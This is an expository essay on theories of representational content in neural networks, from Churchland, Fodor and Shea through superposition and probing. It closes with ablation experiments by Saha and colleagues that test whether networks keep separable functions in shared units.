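The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that an activation pattern's content is its position in activation space, a view known as state-space semantics. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, traces how the view changed in a long exchange with Fodor and Lepore. In its early form, each hidden unit was an axis of the space and stood for some small property, or microfeature. A pattern's coordinates specified a combination of microfeatures, and that combination was its content.

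Fodor and Lepore objected that networks with different numbers of units could not share such a space. If one network has 80 hidden units and another has 81, the extra unit adds an axis, and so a component to the content of every pattern. In their example, "wet and potable" differs in content from "wet and potable and H2O". Equal numbers of units would not help much, because the units of separately trained networks rarely match. If brains worked this way, two people could rarely share a concept.

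Laakso and Cottrell found that colour networks with different numbers of hidden units often had similar distances between their patterns, which suggested a reply. In response, Churchland gave up the microfeatures in 1998. He now held that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other points that have content and on its causal relations to the environment.

But patterns with the same distances between them can represent different things. Four patterns spaced evenly along a line could stand for four temperatures or four levels of loudness, and the spacing would be the same. Similarly, the pixel networks of Dujmović and colleagues matched an ordinary classifier's distances but differed in content. Churchland's causal relations could determine what the patterns stand for, but content would then depend mostly on those relations, and it is unclear what the geometry would add.

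Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that Laakso and Cottrell's criterion preserves neither identity nor similarity of content. They also argued that contents cannot be similar unless they can be identical. The second objection is less serious, because a perfect match between the distances would count as identity, as Shea notes, even if no two trained networks ever reach it.

Two networks can also represent the same contents even when they place those contents at different distances from each other. Suppose both networks sort their inputs into the same three clusters, which lie at 0, 1 and 10 on a line in one network and at 0, 9 and 10 in the other. The correlation between the two sets of pairwise distances is about −0.3, yet a readout from each network can separate the three clusters perfectly.

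Churchland also expected the arrangement of patterns to mirror relations in the subject matter. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, tested this on a wide range of colour networks and found consistent arrangements that matched human judgements of colour. In his face-recognition networks, the arrangement varied between networks and may not have reflected how similar the faces look to people. Colour may be a favourable case because shades that look alike often reflect similar light.

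### Clusters as vehicles

Shea's thesis gives geometry a smaller role. Distances determine which patterns count as the same vehicle but are not part of the content. His vehicles are clusters, so two networks with different weights and numbers of units can share a vehicle if they group the same inputs together.

Shea determines a cluster's content from the correctly classified training inputs whose patterns fall in it. The cluster represents the current input as having a property that those inputs share and that distinguishes them from the inputs in other clusters. The property must also be relevant to whether an input has the properties that the output units stand for. For one of NETtalk's clusters, being a vowel meets these conditions.

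Shea appeals to content to explain why trained networks often classify new inputs correctly. These inputs tend to produce patterns that fall into the existing clusters, although the input codes are new. If this happens because the new inputs share a relevant property with the training inputs, such as being a vowel, the content of the cluster helps explain why the network succeeds. The account also allows for error. If a new consonant produces a pattern in the vowel cluster, the hidden layer misrepresents it as a vowel, even if the output is right.

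If a network fails on new inputs, it may have learned to respond to the wrong property. Shea retells a well-known story about a network that learned to detect tanks in photographs but failed on a new batch. The photographers had taken all the tank pictures in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network had learned to respond to the light. The researchers apparently never published the result, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

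The same reasoning applies to the networks that relied on an added pixel. On Shea's account, their clusters would not represent ships, because the pixel causes new images to fall into the "ship" cluster. But the training images alone would not show this, since every ship in them had both the right shape and the right pixel.

The proposal also requires clusters to affect how later layers process inputs. Shea argues that only closeness in the hidden layer ensures similar treatment by the next layer, but this is too strong because the readout weights also matter. For example, Bullinaria's network pronounced "pint" and "tint" differently although they shared a cluster. A cluster is therefore a reason to suspect that a network treats its members alike, but confirming this requires testing the later layers.

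Finally, what these clusters represent depends on what the outputs represent, which in turn depends on the person who chose the targets. Shea accepts this for artificial networks and suggests that in animals, purposes that evolved by natural selection could determine what the outputs represent.

### Fodor's dilemma

Fodor had a more general objection to connectionism, which applies to clusters as well as to Churchland's points. Connectionists hold that mental representations are distributed, and Fodor asked what they are distributed over. His argument, as Shea reconstructs it, has three premises and a conclusion:

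1. A distributed representation is spread over either neurons or other representations.
2. If it is spread over neurons, the claim is only about how brains implement thought. No theory holds that each thought has a neuron to itself.
3. If it is spread over other representations, it is a compound of them. This is the old theory that people build new concepts out of simpler ones, which fails for most words.
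4. Distributed representation is therefore either mere implementation or nothing new.

Fodor supported premise 3 by arguing that most words have no plausible definition. He also did not think that concepts could be summaries of typical cases, because such summaries do not combine the way concepts do. For example, a typical pet fish is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

Fodor also held, at least in his early work, that most concepts corresponding to single words are innate. He thought all learning consists of testing hypotheses. To test whether something is a carburettor, a person must already be able to represent carburettors, so they cannot acquire the concept through the test.

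Shea rejects premise 1. A network's units are not neurons, and many are not representations either. Before training, a hidden unit carries information about many properties without representing any of them. After training, a cluster may represent vowels even though the individual units it is spread over still represent nothing.

On this view, the things that have content in a trained network can differ from the things that explain how the content arose. Fodor took them to be the same because he assumed that learning, like inference, must make sense as a step from some contents to others. In NETtalk, the vowel cluster has content, but units and weights explain how it formed. Gradient descent uses only activities, errors and weights, and gives the same result whatever the hidden units represent, if they represent anything. Training is a causal process that produces a representation without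 the network inferring the new content from older ones.

For Shea, learning has to extract information from the environment, so a bump on the head that happened to produce a new concept would not count. He illustrates this with John Morton and Mark Johnson's theory of face recognition. Thirty minutes after birth, infants already prefer to look at moving patterns with a face-like arrangement of blobs. This preference leads them to look at faces, and a second system then picks up the statistics that distinguish one person from another. An infant learns to recognise a particular person from the statistics of that person's face. The early preference helps to cause this ability, but the infant's representation of the person is not a compound of blobs.

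### Testing the premises

Connectionists can dispute premise 3, because networks may combine contents in ways that avoid Fodor's objections to definitions and typical cases. Shea grants the premise for the sake of argument.

Premise 2 is plausible for neurons but not for the units of a model, because the units explain how a system learns from statistics, which is a psychological question. If Fodor insisted that psychology deals only with things that have content, the formation of new representations would fall outside psychology by definition, but whether it does is the point in dispute.

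Fodor could also describe gradient descent as hypothesis testing, in which each set of weights is a hypothesis and the error measures how wrong it is. But his argument for innate concepts requires the learner to represent the hypothesis beforehand, and an untrained network has nothing that represents "this is a vowel". NETtalk is an imperfect example because its targets described the speech sounds and so already separated vowels from consonants. Shea's other examples include networks that find clusters in their inputs without targets.

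His claim that NETtalk had no relevant clusters before training is also uncertain, since Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not report an analysis of the untrained network. The argument can hold without it, because on Shea's account a cluster has content only if later processing has come to use it. Clusters in an untrained network would therefore carry information without representing anything. A hidden pattern can also gain content without changing. In lazy training, for example, the readout learns to use patterns that hardly change.

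### Units and directions with content of their own

Another objection to Shea's answer is that single units often do have content. Hinton's generation unit is a good candidate, because its activity tracks a person's generation and later layers can use that information. The units in the colour networks' binary code are poor candidates. The eight digits 11010011 stand for an intensity of 211, but the unit for the last digit shows only that the number is odd.

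The reply to Fodor can hold even if some units have content. NETtalk's input units stand for letters, so one might argue that the vowel cluster is just a compound, "a or e or i or o or u". Shea responds that the letters explain how the cluster comes to respond to vowels but do not define what it represents. This response works if content comes from a pattern's causal relations to the world and its use in later processing, but not if content comes from the pattern's parts.

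Directions are a bigger problem for the idea that clusters are the vehicles. In the lazy networks of Flesch and colleagues, the patterns for the blobs formed a grid instead of a cluster for each answer. The readout could still recover the relevant position because that position varied along a direction in the grid. Shea allows for finer vehicles inside a cluster when later layers respond to differences there, but this does not help if there are no clusters. His later paper, *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021), is less specific. It places representations in distributed patterns of activation, not in single nodes, which leaves room for directions as well as clusters.

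A layer can have more meaningful directions than units, which is called superposition. Two units can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the hidden pattern is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Rectified linear output units turn the negative values into zeros, which leaves only the first feature.

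If the first two features are present, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features are recovered at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every output is zero. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. In this example, each of the three directions stands for a single feature, but neither unit does.

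### Decoding, controls and interventions

Experiments can test the claim that a network has acquired a category or a rule without settling which theory of content is right. A decoder should be able to recover the relevant information from the network's hidden patterns, and a control should rule out that the decoder learned the category or rule by itself. Changing the patterns should also change the network's behaviour in the way the claim predicts.

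In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) carried out all three kinds of test on one task. They trained ten recurrent networks, each with 256 hidden units. In each trial, the network received noisy evidence about the motion and colour of a stimulus, and a signal for which of the two to report. The trained networks were right in about 87% of the trials that had a correct answer.

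Researchers often call a decoder a probe when they use it to study a network. They train it on the hidden patterns and keep the network's weights fixed. Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted motion strength. That direction accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength, and another, nearly perpendicular to it, accounted for 76% of the variation in colour. These figures measure how well the patterns predict a feature, which is the reverse of variance explained, where the feature predicts the patterns.

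The researchers then removed the motion direction from the hidden pattern at every time step, and accuracy changed by less than 0.5%. The hidden pattern contained the motion information, but the network did not depend on that direction. This can happen when a layer carries the same information more than once. For example, one unit might carry the motion exactly and another with some noise. A probe will rely on the exact copy. If the readout uses only the noisy one, removing the exact copy does not change the output.

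A probe may also succeed because of its own training. With 256 adjustable weights and a constant, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 257 patterns. Testing the probe on new inputs reveals this overfitting, but not whether the probe computes the category itself. For example, a probe with its own hidden layer could learn XOR from a layer that only copies the two inputs. Researchers can check for these problems by running the same analysis on an untrained network or with shuffled labels.

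Saha and colleagues needed controls of this kind for a more flexible method. They searched for a linear transformation that divides the hidden pattern into a part sufficient for the motion task, a part sufficient for the colour task, and a remainder. With 15 dimensions for each task, removing the motion part lowered motion accuracy by about 39% and colour accuracy by less than 4%. Removing the colour part had the opposite effect. This result, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation, is stronger evidence than a single drop in accuracy, because general damage to the network would harm both tasks.

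To score the result, the researchers took the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy and subtracted the larger of the two unintended ones. They set negative scores to zero, and a perfect dissociation approaches 1. They then compared the transformation with two controls:

| Transformation | Average score over ten networks |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the correct targets | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same amount of stretching | 0.0009 |
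| Fitted to shuffled targets | 0.010 |

A flexible transformation is thus not enough to produce the separation, which must depend on how the trained networks work.

A claim about a rule also has to hold for inputs unlike those in training. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified the models' internal patterns by clustering them or keeping only their main dimensions. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of input but less so on new ones. In some cases the original model generalised and its simplified version did not, so studying only the simplified version would have led to a wrong conclusion about what the model had learned.

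### Separable functions in shared units

Interventions can also show whether a network keeps two functions separate. The usual method is to look for units that specialise in one function. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues did this in 2019 with recurrent networks trained on many tasks, and found groups of specialised units in some networks but not in those with hyperbolic tangent units.

Saha and colleagues trained similar networks on 11 tasks and compared two that have little in common. In one, the network reports the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. With softplus units, a smooth version of rectified linear units, 74% of the units specialised in one of these tasks. With hyperbolic tangent units, only 30% did. The researchers then removed parts of the hidden layer, chosen in three ways, and scored the double dissociations:

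| How they divided the hidden layer | Softplus units | Hyperbolic tangent units |
|---|---|---|
| Into groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Into groups of directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Into groups of directions after a more general linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the hyperbolic tangent networks, a separation appeared when the researchers removed directions, but not when they removed whole units. Suppose, for example, that a layer has two units, and that one task depends on the sum of their activities and the other on the difference. Removing either unit harms both tasks, but removing the direction (1, 1) erases the sum and leaves the difference intact. In such a network, a group of directions is a better candidate than a single unit for the vehicle of a task's content.

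The method does not separate every pair of tasks. When one task included the other or the two shared their main computation, the best scores were about 0.05 or lower. The higher scores for more flexible divisions call for some caution, because each search started from a simpler division and the researchers kept the version that did best on a related measure, which favoured an improvement. However, they calculated the final scores on new trials.

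Saha and colleagues also report separable functions in larger models, but this evidence is less direct. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, they looked for one part of the hidden pattern that follows an image's content and another that follows its artistic style. They checked which images were nearest neighbours in each part, but did not remove either part. After a general linear transformation, neighbours with the same style were 16 times as common in the style part as in the content part. When they only sorted the units into groups, the ratio was 1.1. With random labels, it stayed close to 1 for every kind of transformation.

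They found a similar separation between grammar and meaning in small language models such as Pythia-410M. These results show that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the models use them separately. Saha and colleagues suggest testing this directly in vision models by removing the content part and checking whether object recognition gets worse while texture judgements do not.
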